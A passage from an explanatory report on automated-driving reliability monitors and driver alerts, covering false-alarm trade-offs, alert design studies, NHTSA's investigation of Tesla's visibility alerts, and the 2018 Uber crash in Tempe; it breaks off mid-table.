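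Wang and Zhou point out that the false-alarm figures are not rates per hour, because the approaches were a selected sample. If an hour of driving contained 20 such approaches, the middle row would mean about one false alarm an hour, but the study doesn't give the actual number of approaches per hour. The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per interval or per approach. When they set the threshold so that about 5% of quarter-second intervals would give a false alarm, 10% of whole approaches contained one.

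Neither study measures how well a monitor detects system failures, because a takeover is not the same as a failure. In Wang and Zhou's data, 60% of takeovers were for turns, lane changes, or stops at places such as traffic lights. In *BATON*, drivers started at least 92.5% of the takeovers themselves. A detector trained on such data learns to predict when people like to drive for themselves, but it can't learn from the most dangerous failures, the silent ones in which the driver noticed nothing and didn't take over.

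### Safety gained and availability lost

A designer who has recordings of actual errors can score a monitor more directly. Salvi, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, use three numbers, each an average over all the images in the test:

safety gain = share of images with an error that the monitor flags

residual hazard = share of images with an error that the monitor misses

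availability cost = share of images without an error that the monitor flags anyway

Suppose a detector makes errors in 10 of 1,000 images. A monitor flags six of those and 50 of the others. Its safety gain is 0.6%, its residual hazard 0.4% and its availability cost 5%. If the car responds to a flag by switching off the assistance, the availability cost measures how much useful driving is lost. If it responds with an alert, the same number measures the share of images that trigger a false alert.

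Salvi and colleagues built a *fuzzy monitor*, which assesses the driving conditions rather than the network itself. It sorts images into ten overlapping groups by weather, road type, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur. A readable rule for each group predicts whether the vehicle detector will be reliable. They compared this monitor with other simple classifiers and with random guessing on roughly 2,300 dashboard-camera images. The next table shows the results for dangerous errors, in which the detector missed a car in the region directly ahead.

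| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.15% | 0.23% | 43% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.22% | 0.35% | 39% |
| Decision tree | 0.11% | 0.38% | 40% |
| Neural network | 0.48% | 0.09% | 77% |
| Fuzzy monitor | 0% | 0.50% | 3% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that their monitor can make the car safer without making it much less available. The table supports only the claim about availability, because the fuzzy monitor rarely interrupted but caught none of the dangerous errors. They attribute the low gain to the test, which used only conditions in which the detector was already fairly reliable, so there were few errors to catch.

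The neural network isn't clearly better, although it caught about 85% of the dangerous errors. It also flagged 77% of the harmless images, and flagging 77% of all images at random would catch about 77% of the errors. The test included only about a dozen dangerous errors, so the difference of eight percentage points amounts to one image. The safety gain and the residual hazard should also add up to the same total for every monitor, which is the detector's own error rate. The totals range from 0.38% to 0.57%, which suggests that the monitors weren't all scored on the same images.

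The scoring method is still useful because it shows that a monitor can do well on one number by always flagging or never flagging. A designer should therefore compare each monitor with random flagging at the same rate. The test needs enough dangerous errors, at least several dozen, to tell monitors apart. The designer also has to convert image counts into event counts. At ten images a second, an availability cost of 3% is more than 1,000 wrongly flagged images an hour, but on the road these would come in runs and produce far fewer separate alerts.

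### How drivers respond after false alarms and misses

The cost rule treats the driver's response as a fixed number, such as 70%, but the response depends on the alerts the driver has already had. People who get many false alarms respond less often or more slowly, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

In experiments by Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (*Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, 2002), false alarms reduced drivers' trust and made them slower to brake. When an alarm failed to sound, drivers were slower to recognize the danger. Too much trust also caused long delays, presumably because drivers were waiting for an alarm that didn't come.

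Lees and Lee distinguish *compliance*, the driver's willingness to respond to an alert, from *reliance*, the willingness to depend on the system to signal danger. False alarms mainly reduce compliance. A system that seldom gives false alarms or misses hazards encourages reliance, which is harmless until the system misses a hazard. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms will therefore make drivers respond better to each alert, but it may leave them less prepared when the system fails to warn them.

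*Imperfect vehicle collision avoidance warning systems can aid distracted drivers* reports on a simulator study of 43 people who did a second task while driving. The distracted drivers responded to alarms from a less reliable warning system by leaving a longer gap to the vehicle ahead, but they relied too much on the more reliable versions and ended up with shorter gaps. Fewer errors therefore don't necessarily make people drive more safely, though this isn't a reason to make a system worse on purpose.

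Song and Wolfe separated misses from false alarms in two experiments with clips from dashboard cameras. In the first, 46 drivers had to indicate as fast as possible whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Every clip contained a hazard, and 80% of the clips had a series of beeps. Beeps that came half a second before the hazard made responses about 0.4 seconds faster, and even beeps that came 0.1 seconds too late helped. Drivers still used the beeps they heard, even though some clips had none.

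In the second experiment, with 48 other drivers, half the clips had no hazard and some of the beeps were false alarms. The beeps no longer helped drivers detect hazards faster, even in the group for whom the presence or absence of a beep was correct 80% of the time.

This suggests that false alarms do more harm than misses, but the experiments also differed in other ways. A hazard was certain in the first but not in the second, and the task was slightly different. The drivers in the second were also attentive and located about 93% of the hazards correctly, so the beeps could help them only a little. Distracted drivers might have benefited more.

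The order of the alerts may matter as well as the number. Weibull, Norell and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, gave 80 drivers in a simulator three alerts, one of them false, that an emergency vehicle was coming up behind them. At their first real alert, drivers delayed the emergency vehicle by an average of 8.5 seconds if the false alert had come before it and 1.6 seconds if it had not.

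By the third alert, which was real for everyone, the delays were 3.6 and 4.0 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant. A bad first impression did considerable harm, but one real alert seems to have undone most of it. If a real failure happens only once in 1,000 hours, a driver might wait years for that real alert. The comparison with emergency vehicles is also imperfect, because drivers who ignored the alert were not putting themselves in danger.

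### When false alarms do little harm

A false alarm has only a small immediate effect. In the simulator study *Influences of Vehicle Communication on Human Driving Reactions*, more than two-thirds of drivers eased off the accelerator after a warning with no hazard, but only about 6% braked. The study concludes that such a warning could in theory cause a crash but is unlikely to.

The longer-term harm depends on whether the driver can tell why the alarm came. Lees and Lee tested this with 64 drivers in a simulator. Everyone met the same 17 events on a city road. Five were dangerous and 12 were harmless, such as a vehicle parking. One group got warnings only for the five dangerous events, and a second got warnings for all 17. A third group got the five warnings plus 12 at random, and a fourth got none.

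In both the second and third groups, therefore, only 29% of warnings were for real danger. The random warnings reduced drivers' trust and compliance, whereas the warnings about visible but harmless events increased both. Drivers didn't need a warning about a parking vehicle, but it showed them that the system detected the same things they did.

Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum (2016), in *Cooperative warning systems*, similarly found that drivers became less willing to follow the warnings after false alarms with no obvious reason, if these came with a sound as well as a picture. False alarms with a plausible reason did not have this effect.

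The number of false alarms probably matters too. Song and Wolfe note that several earlier simulator studies found little loss of compliance, but drivers in those studies had at most eight false alarms, compared with at least 20 in their own. Both are far below the 400 a year in the base-rate example. No experiment of an hour or two can show how people respond after a year with a system whose alerts are nearly always false.

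If the trustworthiness signal triggers an alert because the camera can't see well, a driver squinting into the sun can easily understand why, even if the road turns out to be empty. An alert triggered by unusual values inside the network may seem random to the driver, even when it is statistically justified. A lower threshold would be reasonable for problems the driver can see, if the display also names the cause, and a higher one for problems the driver can't see.

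### Choosing a threshold for the long run

False alarms change how drivers respond, so the threshold that works best for a single alert can work badly over a year of driving. The next table compares two settings of an imaginary monitor, using the same invented costs and assuming one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours. The sensitive setting comes from the base-rate example. The strict setting catches fewer failures but gives only one false alarm every 100 hours.

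| Setting | Failures caught | Crashes the driver averts after an alert | Crashes averted overall | Cost per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | – | 0% | 1,000 |
| Sensitive, drivers still respond | 90% | 70% | 63% | 1,371 |
| Sensitive, drivers have lost trust | 90% | 20% | 18% | 1,821 |
| Strict | 60% | 70% | 42% | 591 |

If drivers kept responding to alerts, the sensitive setting would avert the most crashes, although the interruptions would make it more expensive than having no monitor. Once drivers stop trusting the alerts, it averts fewer than half as many crashes as the strict setting, even though it detects more failures. A designer therefore needs to measure how drivers respond after weeks of use.

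The strict setting is much better than anything in the two studies on real roads, where the best detector caught 27% of takeovers at one false alarm every two hours. One way to get closer to it is to adjust the threshold to the driver. *A New Approach to Customization of Collision Warning Systems to Individual Drivers* (Rakhshan, Ray and Pishro-Nik, 2014) proposes estimating each driver's reaction time from how they respond to traffic lights and to braking vehicles ahead. The system can then warn drivers who react fast later. In the paper's simulation, this cut false alarms by more than 40%. This adjustment is riskier for a driver whose attention varies, because someone who usually reacts in a second may need much longer while the car is steering itself.

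Another way is to take the traffic into account. The 0.2% crash probability in the earlier example was for a road where a vehicle was close enough to matter only 2% of the time. If radar or recent traffic data put that chance at 20%, the same monitor score would mean a 2% crash probability, well above either alert threshold. The car could then alert the driver to doubtful camera output in a queue of traffic but not on an empty road.

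## Showing the signal to the driver

The threshold determines when an alert comes, but the driver's response also depends on how the car presents it. When low sun makes the camera unreliable, the car could lower the level shown by a bar on the dashboard, light a yellow symbol, sound a chime, shake the seat or tap the brakes, with or without the words "Sun in camera". More detailed displays take longer to read, and more noticeable signals are more annoying when the road turns out to be empty.

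### A gauge, a few levels or one alarm

A gauge shows the monitor's score all the time, for example as a bar that shrinks as the glare gets worse. The driver can see reliability falling before it reaches any threshold and start watching the road more closely. But the gauge helps only a driver who looks at it, and a bar at 60% doesn't show the driver what to do. The score also changes several times a second, so the designer has to smooth it, which delays the reading.

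A single alarm needs no interpretation and, if it comes with a sound, can reach a driver who is looking at a phone. But the alarm is the same whether the score is just above the threshold or failure is nearly certain, and the driver gets no warning when the score is below the threshold.

A few graded levels are a compromise, such as a silent yellow symbol when the camera is doubtful and a chime when a failure is likely. The invented costs used for the alert threshold show why this can be worthwhile. Suppose a chime costs the same as the alert there, while a silent symbol costs only a tenth as much because it hardly disturbs anyone, but averts only 20% of crashes instead of 70% because many drivers miss it. For a crash probability p, the average costs are

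do nothing: 1,000p

symbol: 0.1 + 800p

chime: 1 + 300p

The symbol is the best choice when the probability of a crash is between 0.05% and 0.18%, and the chime is better above that. At 0.1%, for example, a chime would be worse than doing nothing, but a silent symbol would be slightly better.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988), in *Likelihood Alarm Displays*, tested alarms that show how likely they are to be right. Participants did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal" or a "no signal" condition. A simulated monitor estimated the likelihood of a signal and presented it as a colour or in synthetic speech. Participants used this information in their decisions and divided their attention better between the two tasks, and it didn't necessarily add to their mental load. However, they weren't driving, and drivers meet real failures too rarely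 to learn from experience what each likelihood level means.

Graded alerts also did well in *Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes, 2004), a simulator study in which drivers used an in-car email system while the vehicle ahead sometimes braked unexpectedly. Drivers kept a larger safety margin with a warning that grew stronger as the danger increased than with a single-stage one. They also trusted the graded warning more and responded inappropriately to fewer unneeded warnings. But a graded warning can start earlier, which may explain part of the larger margin.

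Those warnings were about the road. *Making Adaptive Cruise Control (ACC) Limits Visible* (Seppelt and Lee, 2007) came closer to a trustworthiness signal with a graphic that continuously showed the gap, the closing speed and the time to collision. When the vehicle ahead braked harder than the cruise control could, drivers with the graphic braked faster and more consistently, and none of them crashed. But the graphic displayed the traffic situation, so it would be wrong whenever the sensor lost the vehicle ahead.

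*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive User Interfaces for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes a simulator study in which 59 Swedish drivers rode in an automated car through snow. One group had a continuous display of how well the car could cope. On average, that group took over faster when necessary. They also trusted the car less and spent more time looking at things other than the road.

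This is a good result for a car whose driver is allowed to look away, because the gauge seems to have helped people judge when they could do something else. But in supervised driver assistance, the driver must watch the road all the time, so a gauge that makes looking away feel safe undermines the supervision.

A simpler display can work too. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) describes a simulator experiment in which a symbol showed when the automation was uncertain. The drivers were busy with other tasks, but those shown the symbol had a longer time to collision when the automation failed. They were also more aware that it could fail, yet they trusted it more, the opposite of what Helldin and colleagues found. Designers should therefore judge a display by whether drivers trust the system more when it is reliable than when it isn't, rather than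 by whether it raises or lowers trust overall.

Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation Transparency*, tested a gauge that showed uncertainty as a stylised heartbeat with a number, while drivers in a simulator worked on a visual search task. Drivers adjusted where they looked to the level of uncertainty, and their takeovers were safer. But the gauge increased their workload and interfered with the search task, because both needed the eyes. In a supervised car, the gauge competes with watching the road. At 100 km/h, the car travels 28 metres during a one-second glance at the dashboard.

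A simulator can also give the display information about the failure before it happens, which a monitor on a real road doesn't have. For supervised assistance, two or three levels therefore seem better than a gauge, with the lowest quiet enough to appear fairly often.

### Sight, sound, vibration or a brake pulse

A visual display can show the cause or location of a problem, and drivers who already know about the problem can easily ignore it. However, a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss it. A sound reaches the driver wherever they are looking, but it also reaches the passengers, and loud music can mask it. False alarms also do more harm when they come with a sound. In the experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, the unexplained false alarms that put drivers off were the ones with a sound.

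Vibration in the seat or steering wheel is more private. In *A Comparison of Tactile, Visual, and Auditory Warnings for Rear-End Collision Prevention in Simulated Driving*, Scott and Gray (2008) tested 16 drivers with each of the three kinds of warning and with none. The drivers braked soonest after a vibration, and the difference from the visual warning was statistically significant. Lee, Hoffman and Hayes found that drivers preferred a vibrating seat to a sound and considered it less annoying.

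These experiments tested collision warnings, and the right response to those is nearly always to brake. When the camera is unreliable, the driver first has to look up and check whether anything is there. A vibration can prompt the driver to look up, but it can't easily convey that the problem is the camera. Drivers also won't feel the steering wheel vibrate if they have let go of it, which is likely when the car is steering.

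A brake pulse is a short, light application of the brakes. At 3 m/s² for 0.3 seconds, it slows the car by about 3 km/h. The driver feels it through the whole body, and it prompts them to brake, which is the right response if there is an obstacle. But passengers feel it too, and if the road is empty, the car has slowed slightly for no reason. A pulse makes sense when a second sensor has detected something and hard braking may follow. Doubt about the camera alone doesn't justify a pulse, because the chance of an undetected vehicle in the car's path is usually tiny.

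### Naming the reason

A bare chime leaves the driver to work out what is wrong. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, tested spoken messages with 64 people in a simulated car that braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. People preferred hearing only the reason and drove better when they did. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also more negative feelings.

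The car in that experiment could give the driver a reason. With the trustworthiness signal, whether the car can do so depends on the monitor. One that measures image quality may be able to distinguish glare from fog, but a disagreement between five networks shows only that something is wrong. In that case, an accurate message can only be a request to watch the road, which will seem more arbitrary than a message that includes a reason.

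Drivers raised the same problem in a recent trial on real roads. *Joint Driver, Vehicle, and Road Modeling for Forecasting and Driver Monitoring* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes TriDrive, a research system that considers the traffic when deciding whether to warn an inattentive driver. A glance at a phone may not trigger a warning at a red light, but may do so when the gap ahead is closing. Fourteen people drove the same route in their own cars, once with TriDrive and once with openpilot's driver monitoring. The two devices looked identical, and the drivers weren't told which system was running.

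On a seven-point scale, drivers rated TriDrive's warnings on average 1.79 points more appropriate and 2.67 points more timely than openpilot's, but also 1.17 points more annoying. Seven drivers preferred TriDrive, four preferred openpilot, and three had no preference. The individual scores suggest that annoyance is why more drivers didn't prefer TriDrive. All four who preferred openpilot rated TriDrive's warnings at least as appropriate and timely as openpilot's, but three of them gave TriDrive a 5 or 6 for annoyance. Only one of the seven who preferred TriDrive gave it a 5 or 6.

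Some drivers commented that the warnings were too frequent or too loud, or that they didn't know why a warning was given. One asked for a symbol and danger-coded colours instead of text, saying that a non-native speaker can't read the text in time. A symbol for the cause, such as a sun over a camera, in a colour that shows the urgency would meet that request.

The trial is only indirect evidence about the trustworthiness signal, because TriDrive's warnings are about the driver's attention, not the software's reliability. An experimenter also sat beside every driver. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete comparison of how many warnings each system gave, so the extra annoyance may be due to the number of warnings as much as to their form.

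### What lane-keeping displays miss

In all of these experiments, the display had a signal to show. Many production cars already have a simple reliability display, the lane-keeping symbol, which usually changes when the system can't detect the lane markings. But in the road study by Yang and colleagues, the symbol failed to indicate the problem for about half of the seconds in which the markings had become hard to perceive.

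The estimate is based on how often three signals agreed: the dashboard status, low confidence in a separate camera on the windscreen, and a hard steering input within the next three seconds. The method, latent-class analysis, comes from medicine, where researchers use it to compare imperfect tests for a disease when no test is known to be right.

Let π be the share of seconds with degraded markings. Let s be the share of those seconds that a signal flags, and f the share of all other seconds that it flags wrongly. If the three signals make their errors independently, all three raise a flag in this share of seconds:

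π × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ + (1 − π) × f₁ × f₂ × f₃

The other seven combinations of flags have similar formulas. The eight shares must add up to 100%, so the recordings provide seven independent numbers, just enough to estimate the seven unknowns (π, three values of s and three of f).

The estimate for π, the share of seconds that were degraded, was 13%. The status flagged 47% of the degraded seconds and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. In 1,000 seconds of driving, about 130 would be degraded, and a display showing this status would flag 61 of them and miss 69. It would also wrongly flag about 139 of the 870 good seconds, so only about three in ten of its warnings would be right. The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives, and in ordinary driving an even smaller share of the warnings would be right.

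A direct count gives nearly the same result. The separate camera had low confidence in 4,054 seconds, and the status showed a problem in 1,818 of them, or 45%. The estimate assumes that the two cameras fail independently, but they might tend to fail together. When the study allowed for this, the estimate fell to between 39% and 45%.

The estimate depends heavily on the separate camera, because the seconds the model classifies as degraded are mostly those in which that camera had low confidence. The carmaker's own camera may sometimes still detect the lane well in those seconds, and then a normal display is correct. The 47% is therefore not quite the share of its own failures that a car reports.

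The results also varied by manufacturer.

| Make | Degraded seconds reported | Low-confidence periods never reported | Silent seconds per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota and Lexus | 46% | 50% | 271 |
| Hyundai | 44% | 54% | 209 |
| Honda | 79% | 10% | 37 |

The periods in the third column lasted at least two seconds. A silent second is one when the status was normal but the separate camera's confidence was low. Honda's result suggests that more complete reporting is possible, but it comes from one model and about 74 minutes of driving. The makes were also driven on different roads.

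When a status did report one of these periods, the median delay was zero seconds for all makes combined and one second for Honda, so the main problem is missing reports rather than late ones. The symbol also doesn't mean the same thing in every car. Hyundai's status reported a problem more often on faded markings than on clear ones (23% of seconds compared with 14%), but Toyota's reported one less often (21% compared with 31%).

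In 78% of the silent seconds, the driver was already steering, mostly through a sharp turn. In the other 22%, about 48 seconds per hour, the driver seemed, from the steering force, to be relying on the car to stay in its lane. In 46% of these cases, the car moved sideways by more than 50 cm over the next three seconds, compared with 6% when the status was normal and the separate camera was also confident. After adjustment for speed, bends and vehicle model, the car's position in the lane varied about 60% more after a silent second.

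Part of that movement may be measurement error, because the car's position came from the same separate camera, which is less precise when its confidence is low. But the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight, where the readings should be best, so error probably doesn't explain all of it. The study measured movement within the lane, not crashes.

Drivers' steering didn't seem to depend on the display. They steered hard more often after it showed a problem, but this difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for bends in the road.

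Together with the simulator study by Helldin and colleagues, this is a reason for caution. If a reliability display encourages drivers to look away while it appears normal, a display that misses half the problems could be worse than none. Yang and colleagues suggest applying their method to other displays, including the one that shows whether AEB is available.

### The investigation of Tesla's alerts

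NHTSA's investigation of crashes in poor visibility first focused on how Tesla's FSD reacted and now focuses largely on what it shows the driver. NHTSA opened the preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes. The evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and NHTSA initially described the problem as a failure of the system "to react appropriately" to reduced visibility. When NHTSA closed the preliminary evaluation on 18 March 2026, it described the problem as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

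The follow-up, Engineering Analysis EA26002, opened the same day and covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Besides the nine known crashes, the agency is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. Its main concern is still alerts that were absent or came too late to help.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, and Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024. The next day, according to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't prove one. By Tesla's own count, the update might have affected three of the crashes, so it probably wouldn't have changed the other six. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concerns cover both the original and the updated software.

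Tesla has also tried to remove the need for an alert. On an April 2025 earnings call, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. If that works, the car can keep driving through low sun, which is better than showing the driver any alert. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the hardware and software versions that have the capability.

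In the same letter, dated 2 July 2026, the agency asks about nearly every choice in this section. Tesla must list each alert with its trigger, the confidence value that sets it off, its colour, font size, loudness and duration, and whether the driver can swipe it away. For each crash, Tesla must also state how long before impact the last visibility alert came. The agency wants the alerts sorted into three groups: visual only, visual with a sound, and those the driver never sees.

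It also asks why the "FSD Degraded" alert, which was red with a chime until 2024, is now silent and yellow, and whether Tesla tested how this affects drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. There is a reasonable case for the change, because glare alone isn't an emergency and drivers would soon learn to ignore a red alert that chimed every sunny evening. But a silent yellow alert works only as the lowest of several levels, with a stronger one to follow if the driver doesn't respond. Drivers also can't tell from the word "degraded" what the cause is or what they should do.

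The change can't explain the fatal crash, which happened the year before. Whether it contributed to any of the other crashes depends on which software each car was running, and the agency has asked Tesla for that information too.

What drivers have heard about the car also affects how they interpret an alert. The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk claims that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to a post about the system's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes this has little reason to worry about a yellow symbol.

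The agency also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility and the unneeded braking they cause, and what trade-offs it observed. Tesla's answer would show how it weighed false detections against missed ones. If it made the detector less sensitive to avoid unneeded braking, that could also explain some of the missing alerts.

In a separate investigation of FSD, PE25012, NHTSA is examining similar questions about traffic signals and lane changes. In some of the reported incidents, the car appeared to move into an oncoming lane with little notice. NHTSA is reviewing what warnings drivers get about the system's next move and how much time they have to respond.

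NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, appears to be the most recent development in EA26002. It gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those about the list of alerts, the details of each crash and the false detections. It did not extend the deadline for the question about the colour and the chime, so that answer was still due on 12 August.

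## How far the driver can serve as the backup

Whether Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert is red with a chime or yellow and silent, the driver has to notice it, understand it and act in time. A car that only alerts depends entirely on the driver to do this. Drivers prevent many crashes this way, but people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine gets better.

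### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft, long before cars could steer themselves. She argues that designers who consider people unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator then has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

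Bainbridge cites research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails silently. The half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving, because the view through a windscreen keeps changing. But a supervising driver still has to catch the rare moment when the car is about to do the wrong thing, and there may be no warning on the dashboard.

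Taking over requires skill, and skills fade without practice. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner when taking over, at a moment when something has already gone wrong. This is probably a minor problem so far, because most drivers still drive by hand often enough to stay in practice. It could matter more for people who learn to drive in cars that do most of the steering.

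The person taking over also needs to know what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that some plant operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. A driver who looks up from a phone has a few seconds to find out which lanes are free and how close the lorry behind is.

Meanwhile, drivers' trust in the system grows. Suppose it fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, as in the base-rate example. After 100 hours, about 90% of drivers have never seen such a failure, and after a year of 400 hours, 67% still haven't. Because these drivers have only seen the car cope, they come to believe it can cope with everything.

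Liu and Hiraoka (2018), in *Driving behavior model considering driver's over-trust in driving automation system*, define over-trust as trusting the system with a task that it can't handle. By that definition, a driver who trusts the system no more than before can start to over-trust it because the sun has moved in front of the camera. Their example of over-trust is a fatal crash in 2016, when a Level 2 system's camera failed to detect a white lorry crossing the road in strong sunlight. The driver had held the steering wheel for only 25 seconds of the previous 37 minutes.

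### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested whether inattention is the whole problem, so that making drivers look at the road would solve it. They ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The main result comes from 76 of them, and Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed those 76 drivers' responses in more detail.

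Each driver supervised a Volvo that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h on a track in Sweden. A person in the back seat was really driving, which made the "automation" very reliable. The drivers had learned, in writing or in a class, that the system had limits, such as in dealing with objects in the lane, and that they had to step in when necessary. The car reminded them if they looked away too long or too often, and 30 of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

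After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a stationary dummy car or a garbage bag 60 metres away. The drivers had already glimpsed it from the top of a rise. The Volvo did not brake or give an alert. At 70 km/h, a car covers 60 metres in about three seconds, so a driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds could have stopped by braking at about 6 m/s². Steering around the obstacle was even easier because there was no other traffic.

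Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle, although they were looking at it.

| Group | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel required | 30 | 9 (30%) |
| Hands on the wheel not required | 46 | 12 (26%) |
| Obstacle was a car | 30 | 8 (27%) |
| Obstacle was a garbage bag | 46 | 13 (28%) |
| High trust that the car would cope | 46 | 21 (46%) |
| Medium trust | 4 | 0 |
| Low trust | 26 | 0 |

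About half of those who crashed never started to steer, and none of them braked. Nearly all (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a driver has to understand the need for action, and that looking at the threat or holding the wheel isn't enough. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that a driver who expects the car to brake tolerates more looming, the growth of an obstacle's image in the driver's eye, before acting. Drivers with high trust typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for those with low trust.

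The link with trust is probably weaker than it looks in the table. The drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who had just hit a garbage bag had good reason to say they had relied on the car. The drivers may also have felt safe on a test track with an experimenter on board. But car owners rarely get a class on their system's limits, and they have months to build trust.

The experiment also gave drivers no alert about the obstacle, so it shows only what they do when the system fails without warning. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that an alert would have made drivers respond earlier, but they didn't test this.

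### Trust and late braking

Liu, Hiraoka and Tanaka (2019), in *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system*, measured trust while people drove in a simulator. They had 13 people use adaptive cruise control at 100 km/h and press paddles on the steering wheel whenever they didn't fully trust it. Equipment problems left usable data from ten. The cruise control handled about an hour of traffic well, and then a large trailer ahead swerved around a stopped vehicle that it couldn't deal with.

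Five of the ten drivers crashed, one of them without braking at all. Among the nine who braked, those who trusted the system more during the emergency tended to brake later (a correlation of 0.75). The two most cautious drivers, who fully trusted the system less than 10% of the time, both avoided the crash.

Nine people is a very small sample, and the measure of trust is partly circular. A driver who sees the danger early will both press the paddles and brake, so both measures may reflect how soon the driver noticed the stopped vehicle. Drivers who were too surprised to press anything also counted as having complete trust. The result is consistent with the test-track study but provides little additional evidence.

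*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports another simulator study. Drivers responded to hazards significantly later, and with less time to collision, when a hands-off Level 2 system was driving than when they drove themselves. Most of those driving manually acted before a hazard became urgent.

Evidence from real roads is harder to get because dangerous failures are rare. NHTSA's *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* lent instrumented cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each, in a project that ran from 2015 to 2018. If each drove at a rate of 400 hours a year, they would have driven about 3,700 hours in total. At one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, researchers would see about four.

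Smaller lapses are easier to observe. In the lane-keeping study by Yang and colleagues, drivers sometimes seemed to leave the steering to the car during probable silent failures. Owners interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also admitted to lapses. One said of the first drives with the system, "I was just not paying attention", and another described forgetting to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone.

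### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars, a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was a trained employee whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

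| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian 107 m away; the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle travelling along the next lane, 74 m from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not moving, then travelling along the next lane |
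| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer around; the system holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. The system also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

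Uber had designed the one-second delay to avoid unnecessary braking. If avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk above 5 m/s³, the system waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. But it gave the operator no signal that it was waiting. After that second, it braked to avoid the collision only if it could do so within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, without braking as hard as it could to reduce the impact.

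Uber had reason to worry about hard braking. In 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving its test cars in self-driving mode since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. But Uber had also switched off Volvo's own collision warning and AEB while its system was driving, because the two sets of radars might interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between commands from two sources.

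The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact, before the alert sounded. She had looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Like the drivers on the test track, she had little reason to expect trouble, because she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

### What an earlier alert or harder braking could have changed

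About 19 minutes before the crash, while the show was streaming, the system alerted the operator that it was switching off. She took control three seconds later, close to the average takeover time. This wasn't an emergency, so her response time gives only a rough idea of how fast she would have responded to an urgent alert, but it shows that an alert could get her attention.

The next table shows what different interventions could have achieved. The results for Volvo's AEB and Uber's later software come from the companies. The others are rough calculations from the recorded speeds, using the hardest braking that police found possible on that road, about 9 m/s², unless the table gives another limit.

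| Intervention | Seconds before impact | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, if the operator takes 3 s to brake | 4.3 | The car just stops in time |
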